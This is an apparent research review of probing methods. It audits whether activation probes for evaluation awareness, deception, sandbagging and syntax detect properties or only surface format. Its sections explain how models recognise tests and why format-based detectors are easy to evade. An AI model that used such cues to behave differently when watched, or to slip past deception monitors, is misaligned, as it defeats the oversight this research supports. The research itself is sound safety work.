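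Devbunova checked three other explanations. Benchmark questions were longer than chat messages, with a median of 248 characters against 113, so Devbunova divided the lengths into 30 bins and drew equal numbers from both sources in each bin, which left 1,076 prompts per source. Some rewrites also contained an answer that DeepSeek had filled in. The probe classified only 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94 to 95 per cent afterwards, so the answers had been hiding part of the effect. Finally, DeepSeek rewrote the chat messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure. The probe classified almost none of these as tests, so it was responding to layout rather than formality.

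The 94.5 per cent figure is good evidence that format has an effect. The probe was trained on the original versions of these messages, labelled "deployment", which should have made it more likely to classify the rewrites as "deployment" too.

The zero for casual evaluation prompts is weaker evidence. MuTual is a benchmark for reasoning about dialogue, but Devbunova used only the first line of each conversation and calls this an approximation. An opening line without a question contains little to suggest a test, so "deployment" may be the sensible answer.

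### Does the repaired probe read context or source?

The second probe gets nearly everything right, and Devbunova concludes that it has learned the context. But each cell comes from its own source, and crossing format with context doesn't remove differences between sources. If each source adds its own shift $s$ to the activations, the difference between the evaluation and deployment averages is

$$2u + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{\text{benchmarks}} + s_{\text{MuTual}} - s_{\text{ShareGPT}} - s_{\text{rewrites}}\right)$$

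This design removes the format term $v$ but doesn't force the bracket to be zero. The probe could score just as well by distinguishing original benchmark questions from DeepSeek's prose, and MuTual's dialogue from ShareGPT's messages. Length may also help the probe, because Devbunova matched it only between the benchmarks and ShareGPT, and the MuTual lines are shorter.

The test split doesn't rule this out. Devbunova used a standard 80/20 split of the pooled data, so all four sources appear in both the training and test sets. A message and its rewrite share a label, and one can fall in the training set and the other in the test set. This kind of leakage raises accuracy.

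Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from two other benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as an evaluation. If the second probe had learned to recognise evaluations in general, it should have flagged some of them. The result is consistent with the source explanation but doesn't prove it, because the prompts are mostly plain requests that a model could mistake for a real user's.

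A better test would hold out sources for both classes. One could train the probe on MMLU, ARC and MuTual against ShareGPT and its rewrites. One could then test it on GSM8K and a different dialogue benchmark against messages from WildChat, another collection of real conversations, using a different language model for the rewrites. The benchmark questions should also go through the rewriter, so that its style appears in both classes. If the probe still separated the classes, features specific to the training sources could not be the reason.

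A placebo like Braun's would help to interpret the result. It could be a probe trained to separate ShareGPT from WildChat, where there is no difference between tests and deployment to detect. If that probe also scored close to 100 per cent, a similar score in the table would be little evidence that a probe had detected context.

### Later studies of the same question

Instead of a standard probe like Devbunova's, Nguyen and colleagues had used one trained on paired answers to the same question, which might work better on the crossed prompts. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of probe on ten Gemma models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. The AUROCs on Devbunova's crossed prompts range from 0.63 to 0.75 and average 0.70, compared with 0.73 for the same models on the Situational Awareness Dataset.

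This kind of probe loses little when format no longer predicts the label, which seems to count against the format explanation, but the scores come from the best layer, chosen on the test prompts themselves. The best layer is the same on both datasets for only two of the ten models. Averaged over all layers, the AUROC on the crossed prompts is about 0.51. Noël's sign-flipped directions, which carry no information about evaluation, were equivalent to AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.72 on the other dataset. Without a similar baseline for the crossed prompts, a best-layer AUROC of 0.70 is weak evidence that the probe detects evaluation.

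Nayan and colleagues also report that a trained probe keeps an AUROC of at least 0.98 when they rewrite the prompts, even as the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's own judgements falls from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent. They conclude that the internal signal doesn't depend on format. But each of the three rewrites for which they list probe scores adds the same passage to every prompt and keeps the original wording, which separates the classes almost perfectly. One passage is an instruction to answer in a fixed computer-readable format, and the other two are statements that the assistant is being tested. If the probe tracked whether the model thinks it is being tested, adding such a statement to every prompt should have narrowed the gap between the classes, but the gap hardly changed.

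Their results for the models' own judgements are more informative. When they asked 32 models to classify the crossed prompts, the best reached an AUROC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 on ordinary transcripts to 0.491, because it classified benchmark-style prompts as tests whether or not they came from users. Devbunova's standard probe made the same mistake on the same model. The probe may therefore have correctly detected what the model took the prompts for, even though it misclassified where they came from.

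In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) address this problem by labelling each prompt according to the model's behaviour instead of the prompt's source. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it takes a prompt for an evaluation. With a system prompt that reminds the model of its role, the sign appears on 99.7 per cent of MMLU questions, 5.0 per cent of HarmBench prompts and 14.8 per cent of WildChat messages. By this measure, labelling every benchmark prompt an evaluation would mislabel nearly all of HarmBench.

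The fine-tuned model clearly uses format as a cue, but not as its only one. If the system prompt also states that the interaction is not an evaluation, the rate on MMLU falls from 99.7 to 0.1 per cent, although the questions and their layout are unchanged. The fine-tuning itself may have created part of the link between format and the sign, because it used benchmark items as examples of evaluation and WildChat messages as examples of deployment.

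Probes built on the original model did not predict the sign reliably. The best of ten had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. One contrastive probe scored 0.931 on the BBH benchmark but 0.477 on WildChat. BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a surface cue can predict labels even when they are taken from behaviour.

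The question remains open. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes an attempt to suppress structural cues inside the network, but one of its comparisons is between GSM8K problems and WildChat messages, which differ in both format and context.

### Deception probes and a change of format

A new format can reverse a probe's ranking. On five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on free role-play dialogues scored between 0.157 and 0.273 at detecting deception in a sandbagging dataset of multiple-choice answers, because they usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones. Reversing the sign would have given roughly 0.73 to 0.84, but researchers would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know to do this.

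The reversal depended partly on which activations were averaged. The original probes averaged over the whole response and scored 0.221 for Llama-3.2-3B. A new probe that averaged only the last four tokens scored 0.577. Replacing every response with one fixed sentence that stated the chosen answer raised the whole-response score to 0.428 but lowered the four-token score to 0.385.

These results don't show that format caused the reversal, because the fixed sentence also removed the model's reasoning. The source of the questions is another possible cause. A question's benchmark alone predicts the sandbagging label with an AUROC of 0.946, and there were too few exceptions to separate the effect of the benchmark from that of sandbagging. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tries to fix this problem on similar data by having a language model choose the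 activation components that seem to encode behaviour rather than surface patterns. That choice is still a guess about what the components encode, whereas a crossed dataset would test that directly.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran a more controlled experiment. They asked models factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as a character such as a flat-earther, and kept the questions on which the assistant was right and the character wrong. The system prompt then predicts the label perfectly. To break that link, they placed both answers under the character's prompt.

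Another test puts truth in conflict with obedience. The model is told to give its answer in square brackets, and the probe is used to compare a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe trained on | Own prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
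| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Such statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The third probe was trained on paired data, in which the prompt could not predict the label, and it kept its score when both answers shared a prompt. But the truthful answers in that data always repeated what the prompt had stated. Pairing did not remove this regularity, and the probe has the lowest score of all when truth conflicts with obedience.

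von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe by adding examples in which the model is under orders to give the wrong answer. Its perfect score in the final column is unsurprising, since the test resembles those examples. Its lead on the character questions is better evidence that the extra examples help, although its training data also cover one more topic than the fourth probe's.

### What design costs

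A redesigned dataset can contain new regularities, because a crossed design controls only for the features its author thought to cross. When von Klinski and colleagues placed a truthful answer under the flat-earther's prompt, the answer became unlikely and also disobeyed the prompt, so they built separate tests for likelihood, the character's beliefs and obedience. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passes all three almost perfectly but scores 0.171 when the answers share a prompt. Some other regularity must be lowering this score, and nobody has identified it yet.

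Careful matching also narrows what the data cover. Noël wrapped identical task texts in six framings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, giving 36 contrasts per model. For one contrast, directions built from two separate halves of the tasks were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9995), but directions from different contrasts had an average similarity of only 0.37. The correlation between the probe's score and model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the wording, and was positive for 21 of the 36 contrasts.

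So a perfectly matched pair can still yield a direction that mostly reflects the pair's wording. Adding more tasks would not help much. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine different contrasts, even if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. For a set like the 16 pairs in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the range of framings therefore matters more than the number of pairs.

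Some properties also can't be separated completely from the form of the text. Activations are a function of the text, so a model can recognise a test only if something in the text differs from an ordinary request. Removing every such difference would leave nothing for the model or the probe to detect. An experiment can therefore test whether the model relies on answer options or on an explicit announcement of the test, but not whether it recognises tests without any cue.

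Finally, crossed data differ from the data people would use the probe on. Few real users format their questions like MMLU, and a flat-earther rarely gives the correct answer. If tests and benchmark formatting usually go together in practice, a probe that relies on format may work well there, even though it fails on Devbunova's rewrites and would fail on a test that looks like a chat.

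## What a probe score can show once its baseline is explained

How much a high baseline weakens a result depends on what the researcher wanted to conclude. A probe that detects multiple-choice layout may be good enough for sorting prompts, but its score is not evidence that a model recognises tests.

### Four claims behind one score

Papers on probing tend to shift between four claims, each stronger than the last. The table matches each claim with the comparison that tests it.

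| Claim | Comparison that bears on it | What a high baseline means |
|---|---|---|
| The label is predictable from the data | Format-only baseline against the true chance level | The claim is true, and surface features are enough |
| The label is readable from the activations | Real labels against a global shuffle, with a control task to check for memorising | After a global shuffle, probably an error in the pipeline; on a control task, a probe that can memorise |
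| Training made the label more readable | Trained network against a random-weight baseline | Training accounts for less of the score |
| The network uses what the probe reads | Deleting the probe's directions against deleting random ones | Deletion does damage whatever it removes |

The same baseline can support one claim and weaken another. In Sun and Kazakov's study of tool calls, the high score from position alone is good evidence for the first claim. The probe's lead over the shuffled baseline supports the second claim, and its lead over the untrained network supports the third. Sun and Kazakov didn't test the fourth claim, because they changed the text the agent read, not its activations.

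### The label and the property

All four claims are about a label, but paper titles usually name a property such as deception or reasoning. Construct validity is whether a score measures the property it is said to measure. A vocabulary test in tiny print may rank pupils the same way every time, but it partly measures eyesight, and testing more pupils would not fix that.

Evidence of construct validity has to come from items on which the property and its rivals predict different labels. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes three such checks for a probe of moral content: holding out words, paraphrasing the test sentences, and writing pairs in which a surface feature is misleading. The paper itself relies on a fourth check, in which both sentences in a pair contain the same morally loaded verb. Individual words therefore reveal little (a classifier that uses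 them scores 0.63), but the probe scores 0.85 on sentence constructions absent from its training data. The paper concludes that no single surface feature could produce this result. That conclusion is too strong, because a feature shared by all the constructions would still let the probe succeed, as obedience did in von Klinski and colleagues' paired data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail:

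- Estimation error is variation due to luck, or selection without a correction for it. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, trained 480 probes for evaluation awareness and chose the best layer for each training set by its score on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a linear probe looks for black and white discs in Othello-GPT.
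- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between estimate and claim occurs when the researcher measures one quantity and reports another. The paper's example is taking the fact that a probe can decode a concept as evidence that the network computes it.

Leftover structure causes the last two problems. If format and label overlap only partly, the score correctly estimates the wrong quantity, and conditional probing can bring it closer to the right one. If they overlap completely, as in Sahoo and colleagues' reasoning data, the problem is non-identifiability, and no baseline computed on those items can solve it.

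For methods that only predict, such as probes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the permitted explanations, for instance by using smaller probes. This helps little against leftover structure, because a small probe can read a format marker at least as easily as it can read deception. The paper's remedy for causal methods, asking more varied questions, is more useful here. In its example, a network copies an input bit to two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. On ordinary inputs, either unit alone explains the output perfectly, but forcing each unit to 1 while the input is 0 shows that both matter. Crossed items can similarly separate two explanations of a probe's score, because format and property predict different answers on them, whereas adding thousands of items of the original kind would not.

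### Correct answers and answers the model believes

Two properties can also coincide even when the format is the same. For example, an answer's correctness usually matches the model's own judgement of it. Lu sampled eight answers to each question, kept one right and one wrong answer where both occurred, and then asked the model whether each was correct. Lu took the activations from the end of each answer, before asking this question. The informative cases are right answers that the model confidently judged wrong and wrong answers that it confidently judged right.

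Directions built from correctness labels alone tended to follow the model's opinion, so Lu built a balanced direction. Lu took the difference between right and wrong answers separately among the answers the model endorsed and those it rejected, then averaged the two differences. When tested on another subject, this direction had an AUROC for correctness between 0.167 and 0.441 across four models, which means it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones in the conflicting cases. The corresponding direction for self-judgement scored between 0.572 and 0.928. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, the correctness direction scored below 0.5 in all 16 comparisons, while the self-judgement direction scored above 0.5 in every one.

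It seems odd that a balanced direction should still follow self-judgement. One possible reason is that the two shifts in the activations are not at right angles, as the earlier calculation for crossed designs assumed. Let $o$ be $+1$ for a right answer and $-1$ for a wrong one, let $s$ be $+1$ or $-1$ for endorsed or rejected, and suppose that the average activation shifts by $ou + sv$. Balancing gives a direction along $u$, and an answer's score along it is

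$$o\,|u|^2 + s\,(u \cdot v)$$

In the conflicting cases $s = -o$, so the ranking reverses whenever $u \cdot v$ is larger than $|u|^2$. The confounder can therefore still affect the scores even after a crossed design removes it from the direction. This would also explain the reversals that Lu found within a single subject, in seven of eight cases. Training a probe on all four kinds of answer could tilt its direction away from $v$ and might work better, but Lu tested only differences between averages.

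A format-only baseline would probably not reveal this. Lu's result held even when the conflicting cases matched in length. On ordinary answers, where correctness and self-judgement mostly agree, such a probe would look accurate but miss the errors that the model judges correct. Lu deliberately selected confident conflicts, so the study does not estimate how common those errors are.

### Can any baseline establish grammar?

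Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, suggest that probes may score well just by using information about neighbouring words. They trained probes to name a word's neighbours from the word's own vector, with 8,282 words to choose from. The probes named the next word correctly 62.3 per cent of the time on BERT's third layer, and the previous word 51.2 per cent on the second. On the context-free layer, accuracy for any neighbour was between 6 and 12 per cent.

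A probe that can recover a word and its neighbours can infer much of the grammar from them. Kunz and Kuhlmann's "context-only hypothesis" is that syntax probes use only this information, and they argue that none of the usual baselines can reject this hypothesis. Random word vectors and control tasks test only for memorisation, and context-free vectors contain no information about the neighbours. A random network preserves that information, but a trained network may score higher simply because it compresses the information better. They suspect that no adequate baseline can exist until researchers fully understand the network.

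Weakening the probe didn't settle the matter either. With up to 1,024 training examples, a probe for types of grammatical relation did better on BERT's context-free layer than on layer 6, the best layer for the task. The length of the vectors also affected the scores. Joining ELMo's word vectors to copies of themselves adds no information, yet they scored higher than the first contextual layer until the probe had seen about 2,048 examples. With all the data, the contextual layer scored higher, at 85.7 per cent to 72.9.

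This is a serious objection to the claim that a network represents grammar as linguists describe it. It weakens the claims about readability much less, and Kunz and Kuhlmann accept that probes can measure how easily a task can be learned from the activations. Part of the difficulty is that grammar itself depends on which words are next to each other. Conditional probing, which came a year later, can partly test the objection by giving the baseline the neighbouring words and checking whether the activations add anything. If they do, a sceptic can still say that the activations add a convenient encoding of the neighbours, but the second and third claims are about that kind of encoding.

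In an artificial setting, researchers can build a stronger baseline. For *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a language model on a million short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text showed the grid before and after each program, but never the steps in between. They then trained probes to read the robot's position and heading at those hidden steps. A large enough probe could work these out from the commands alone, so for the baseline they relabelled the steps using a second language in which the commands swap meanings. For example, "turn right" might turn the robot left. The new rules are as hard to learn as the old ones, but the model was never trained on them.

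Write $a(N, L)$ for the accuracy of a probe for language $L$ on a network trained on language $N$. With $M$ as the real language and $M'$ as the altered one, the effect of training on the right language is $a(M,M) - a(M',M)$, and measuring it would require training a second network. Jin and Rinard measure $a(M,M) - a(M,M')$ instead. If

$$a(M,M') \geq a(M',M)$$

then the measured difference can't be larger than the one they want, so a positive result means that training helped. They argue that the symmetry between the two languages guarantees this condition.

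Their largest probe was about 58 per cent accurate at steps where no training programs had ended, and about 51 per cent accurate at steps where some had. Training contributed less to the higher score, which was only 7 points above the result with the altered language, while the lower score was roughly 15 points above.

This is good evidence for the third claim but not for the fourth, since nobody altered the model's activations. The method also requires knowing what the text would have looked like under different rules. Jin and Rinard admit that this may be impossible for parts of speech, because it is unclear what English would be like if "dog" were an adverb.

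### Information that the network does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For one set of networks, they kept only pairs with both sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these networks still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors, since the two scores fell to 63.1 and 63.8 when the vectors started out random.

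Ravichander and colleagues also trained networks to say whether two strings began with the same letter, after inserting the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. The "c" was useless for the task, but a probe could detect it far above chance. They describe this as learning to encode the property incidentally. Untrained networks also pass on their input, so learning may have contributed little to the result. Either way, a high probe score is not evidence that the network needs the information.

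If networks relied on the syntax that probes recover, one might expect models with better probe scores to be better at grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained three kinds of probe to reconstruct a sentence's grammatical tree. They also measured how often each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, using BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs.

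None of the probes significantly predicted the overall BLiMP score. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement (such as using "herself" rather than "himself" for a woman) showed a significant link, and only for two of the probes. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this link is spurious, because a control probe for word similarity predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which should have been unrelated. But adding the control probe to the regression for anaphor agreement hardly changed the syntax probes' effect, so the control gives no specific reason to dismiss the link.

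The connection was also weak within individual models. For most models, on three of the four difficult sets, the probe was right and the model wrong about the sentence, or the reverse, in roughly 40 to 60 per cent of cases.

The paper concludes that probing does not predict performance on these tests, but 32 models are too few to establish that. For the best-known of the three probes, the published fit implies a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.08 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Comparing models also can't show whether any one of them uses its tree, because their BLiMP scores may differ for other reasons.

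### Deleting what the probe reads

Testing the fourth claim directly requires changing the activations while the network runs. Belinkov describes early attempts with conflicting results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's activations, and the model became better at matching verbs to their subjects. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from the activations and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not always reduce performance much.

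*Don't Ask* (2026) reports a test of the first kind. It pushes a model's activations along a probe's direction, then has a judge pick which of two responses came from the positive push. Across 32 combinations of model and concept, the judge was right 63 to 97 per cent of the time, with a median of 82. This supports the probes' construct validity, because the direction changes the text as its name suggests. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction.

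To test reliance, researchers often delete the probe's direction $w$, a vector of length 1, from each activation vector:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

To test whether a network needs a property, researchers try to delete it from the network's activations and see whether performance drops. *Refit the Probe* shows that neither result answers the question, because the information is still in the activations. A new probe trained on the altered activations recovered the original accuracy in every case the paper checked, for example 0.987 before deletion and 0.988 after.

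Suppose a network stores a value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and a probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$ perfectly. Even so, the network fails if its later layers use the first copy. If they use the second, its output doesn't change.

The paper's alternative is to delete a direction, refit the probe, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance or the number of deletions reaches a limit. The method then deletes all these directions together and compares the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. Deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9 per cent of the network's lead over chance on the odd-or-even and $S_3$ tasks. Deleting the whole set removed between 78 and 98 per cent of that lead in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random directions removed at most 3.9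 per cent.

These drops are less surprising than they look, because the label in these tasks is the network's own answer and most of the deletions took place at the last layer, just before the output step. The bracket task is more informative because the deletion was at the first layer of a transformer. Removing 32 of the 128 directions there caused a drop of 83 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for random directions. Removing 100 random directions caused a drop of 59 per cent, so this kind of experiment can have a high baseline too.

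These deletions may leave a nonlinear trace of the property. In the larger pretrained networks, the probe fell to chance before the limit was reached in only 4 of 16 runs. The method also deletes everything that predicts the label linearly, including leftover structure. If format and label coincide in the data, a drop in performance shows only that the network uses one or the other. Interventions on activations, like probes, therefore need data in which format and label vary independently.

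### When a format detector is good enough

Someone who wants a detector and has no theory about the network to test can accept a probe that relies on format. In the earlier support-ticket example, a probe that uses only the first digit of the ticket number sorts 90 per cent of tickets correctly, and the company may not care that it doesn't use the message.

This works until the company renumbers its departments. A detector that relies on layout to recognise tests has the same weakness, as Devbunova's rewritten chat messages showed. Its rate of false alarms also depends on how ordinary users write. On a service for schools, where perhaps 30 per cent of ordinary messages are quiz questions, it would wrongly flag about 30 per cent of ordinary messages. Relying on format is most dangerous when someone benefits from escaping detection, because the layout of a message is easy to change.

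When the prompt format is stable, a classifier that reads only the text may work as well as a probe. Anyone who can label a few hundred typical prompts could train both and keep the one that does better on prompts collected later.

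## How to audit a probing framework, step by step

Anyone who wants to claim more than that a detector works has to find out why the baselines score as they do. Several causes can act at once, and a faulty split distorts every later comparison, so the order of the checks matters:

1. Write down the claim and every variable that groups the items.
2. Search the training and test sets for duplicates and shared templates.
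3. Shuffle the labels globally, refitting the probe each time.
4. Fit a format-only baseline.
5. Shuffle the labels within each group.
6. Probe an untrained network.
7. Score the probe within groups, and on groups absent from training.
8. Report every baseline with its spread.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 need only the inputs and the labels, so a researcher can finish them before extracting any activations.

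### The claim, the groups and the split

The claim determines which baseline matters most, and it should go no further than the experiment supports. Sun and Kazakov replaced activations inside the agent's model, which shifted the probe's reading later in the conversation but did not change which tool the agent called. They therefore claim only that the model represents the dependencies between calls, not that it uses them to choose its next call.

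A grouping variable is a property that several items share, such as a template, source, author, date or position, and the proportion of positive labels may differ between its values. Ben-Ami and colleagues check for such variables while building their datasets. Before they run the network, their program computes how well each visible property of the input predicts the label, and it stops if any AUROC differs from 0.5 by more than 0.10. They then change how they sample the data and keep the threshold fixed. Some cues can't be removed, such as elapsed time in a clip that keeps growing, and the program reports these by name. Checking properties one at a time can miss cues that predict the label only in combination, so the format-only baseline is still needed.

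One of their experiments shows how badly a reasonable split can distort a probe's score. They pasted coloured objects into cooking videos and asked two questions about the same frames, one about the object in the video and one about an object that never appeared. Their main split kept all questions about one object in the same fold, which put the two questions about the same frames into different folds. A probe on the raw visual features, which are identical for both questions, scored 0.069 with this split and 0.500 when both questions were in the same fold.

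A researcher can measure how much a leak matters by scoring the same probe under a random split and a grouped one. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) did this for GPT-2 and found that the random split raised AUROC by at most 0.011. Both classes of prompt used the same contexts, so recognising a context probably revealed little about the label.

### Shuffles and baselines

In a global shuffle, the researcher has to repeat every choice that the labels influenced, including the layer and the penalty on large weights. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, the best-layer shuffled scores average 0.557 over 16 combinations of model and writing style, so a best-layer score on the real labels there has to beat 0.557, not 0.5. Other controls need similar care. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained their control probes with the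 penalty they had chosen for the real labels, and choosing a new one for the control probes might have raised their scores a little.

A chance-level score on globally shuffled labels does not rule out duplicates across the training and test sets. If two near-identical items share a label, the shuffle relabels them independently, so memorising one no longer helps the probe predict the other's label. An audit should therefore still search for duplicates, even when the shuffled score is exactly 0.5.

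The case for format-only baselines is especially clear in research on membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested eight published datasets with "blind" classifiers that did not use the model, and these beat the best published result on all eight. In one dataset, WikiMIA, the training texts come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the other texts from pages about events after the start of 2023. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the best published method identified 43.2 per cent of the training texts, a rule based only on the latest date in each text identified 52.3 per cent, and a classifier that counted words identified 94.7 per cent.

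Later work on activations had the same problem. Braun describes a probe by Liu and colleagues that reached an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA. It scored only 0.540 and 0.519 when they tried it on models whose developers had deliberately trained them on some items of a dataset and not on others. The developers had used those items just once or twice in training, so the probe may have had little to detect. But we would also expect this drop if much of the WikiMIA score came from dates and topics.

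A format-only baseline needs the same split as the probe. On BookMIA, another of the eight datasets, which contains passages from books, a word-count baseline reached an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.880 for the best published method. When Das and colleagues put all of each author's passages on the same side of the split, the word-count score fell to 0.803, still far above chance but below the published method's score. The ranking on this dataset therefore depends on the split.

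Word counts are a good first baseline because they don't require knowing in advance which cue matters. Braun adds short character sequences, measures such as length and the share of digits, averaged word embeddings, and the likelihood of the text under a second model that has not seen the items. Large feature sets can overfit, so it is worth fitting each kind of feature separately as well as all of them together, and comparing the probe with whichever baseline does best.

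The researcher can quickly test whether group membership can raise the score on the within-group shuffle by counting the positives in each group and training a probe to predict the group. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* used such probes to predict which dataset a brain recording came from, and they scored 1.000 on all five pretrained networks. If diagnoses were more common in one dataset than another, a probe trained on both could make full use of that difference.

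Ben-Ami and colleagues explain their shuffled score of 0.578 in the same way. Some of their video sources have more "ready" moments than others, and the activations reveal the source. They therefore compare their probe's 0.827 with 0.578 rather than 0.5. A researcher can also calculate the highest score that the group shares allow. If the shuffled score is clearly above that, something else must also be raising it. The groups also need to be large enough and contain both classes.

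The EEG study illustrates why an untrained network and a format-only baseline are both necessary. One task was to distinguish healthy people from people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia. Simple hand-made features scored 0.734 on this task in the main analysis. In a separate comparison, a pretrained network called REVE scored 0.570 and a copy with random weights scored 0.667, so pretraining evidently gave the probe no advantage on this task.

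On a second task, detecting seizures, REVE scored 0.793 and the random copy 0.691, so pretraining did help. But a classifier using hand-made features scored 0.739, and the 95 per cent interval for REVE's lead over it runs from −0.004 to 0.112. With 23 patients, the study can't establish that REVE outperforms the hand-made features, and readers wouldn't know this if the paper had reported only the random copy.

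If the same words or other units appear in both the training and test sets, the researcher should also run a control task with a small probe and a large one.

### Scores within groups, and their spread

The within-group score is the average of the groups' AUROCs, weighted by each group's number of pairs. Groups with only one class drop out, and auditors should report how many items those groups contained. The second test holds out whole templates or sources, which makes it harder because the probe can't learn how the held-out groups express the property.

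The usual formula for the chance spread of an AUROC assumes a single held-out test set. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* found that pooling scores from cross-validation made the spread about 1.4 times as large, so reaching the same precision takes nearly twice as many items. The paper's simpler recommendation is to use one held-out split, where the formula holds.

Undocumented settings can matter more than sampling. Noël scored evaluation-awareness directions under 12 variants of the method, all consistent with its published description. The variants differed in details such as which layers could be selected as the best, whether the average excluded blank tokens, and how the prompt file marked line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance in the score, roughly ten times the share due to the model.

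### From patterns of scores to causes

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Global shuffle clearly above nominal chance | Leakage of labels into training, or a wrong chance level | Recompute chance from the class shares, and choose the best layer afresh in every shuffle |
| Global shuffle at chance, within-group shuffle above it | Groups with different shares of positives | Compare with the score that the group shares allow |
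| Untrained network level with the format-only baseline | Cues in the input | Give a probe the untrained activations and the format features together, and see whether it gains |
| Control-task score rises with the size of the probe | Memorisation of recurring units | Use a smaller probe, or a split with no shared units |
| Any score far below chance | Related items with opposite labels in different folds | Keep related items together |
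| Good score within known groups, poor score on new ones | A cue specific to those groups, or a property that each group expresses differently | Train on more groups |

Several rows can apply to the same probe. On the chain-of-thought states, the probe could partly learn a label fixed by position, and differences in success rate between positions also slightly raised its score on the within-position shuffle.

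The third row needs its follow-up check because equal scores can have different causes. The cause is certain for the remainders in Gomezjurado Gonzalez's Collatz study, but only a good guess for natural text.

Researchers sometimes dismiss scores below chance too quickly. Sun and Kazakov's probe on the trained network's embedding layer has an AUROC of 0.205. They treat this as 0.795 with the sign reversed and conclude that the layer already carries information about dependencies. But the probe learned its sign from the other trajectories, and a real signal should have kept that sign on the trajectory left out. Leaving out one group at a time can by itself push scores below 0.5, because removing a group with many positives leaves fewer positives in training. Sun and Kazakov's probe weights the two classes equally, which should prevent this, so the cause is unclear. For now, the score is better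 evidence of a problem with the folds or the probe than of information in the embeddings.

### Testing the audit itself

An audit is itself an analysis, so it can be wrong. Neuroscientists faced this problem when they began applying classifiers to brain scans. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) proposed a general remedy: running the analysis used on the real data, unchanged, on data where the right answer is known.

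Their main example is a small experiment with four scanner runs. Each run shows conditions A and B once, with A first in two runs and B first in the other two. Suppose the brain signal is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second trial, whatever the condition. The averages for A and B are then equal, and a t-test correctly finds no difference. But a classifier trained on three runs and tested on the fourth gets every trial wrong. If the test run began with A, then A came second in two of the three training runs, so the classifier has learned to associate A with 20, while A is 10 in the test run.

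Görgen and colleagues ran the classifier on each design variable in place of the brain data. Accuracy is 100 per cent for the condition itself, 50 for the run number and 0 for the order of the trials, which shows that order is the source of the problem. A t-test on the volunteers' reaction times would not reveal this, because it has no training and test sets. Holding out one run of each kind for testing brings the accuracy for order to 50 per cent. The equivalent check for a probe is to run the same kind of classifier on the template number or position, using the same folds as for the activations.

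A negative control is a test on data where the property is known to be absent. In Görgen and colleagues' second example, volunteers pressed a left button 12 times per run and a right button 3 times, and the analysis averaged the brain signal for each button. It found significant differences across much of the brain within two seconds of the press, before blood flow could have responded. On 10,000 sets of pure noise, the same analysis gave a significant result 33 per cent of the time, instead of the expected 5 per cent. Averages of 3 trials vary more than averages of 12, and even a linear classifier can use a difference in spread to gain some accuracy. With equal numbers of trials, the rate fell to 5.4 per cent. Probes on activations averaged over a text could have the same problem if one class contains longer texts.

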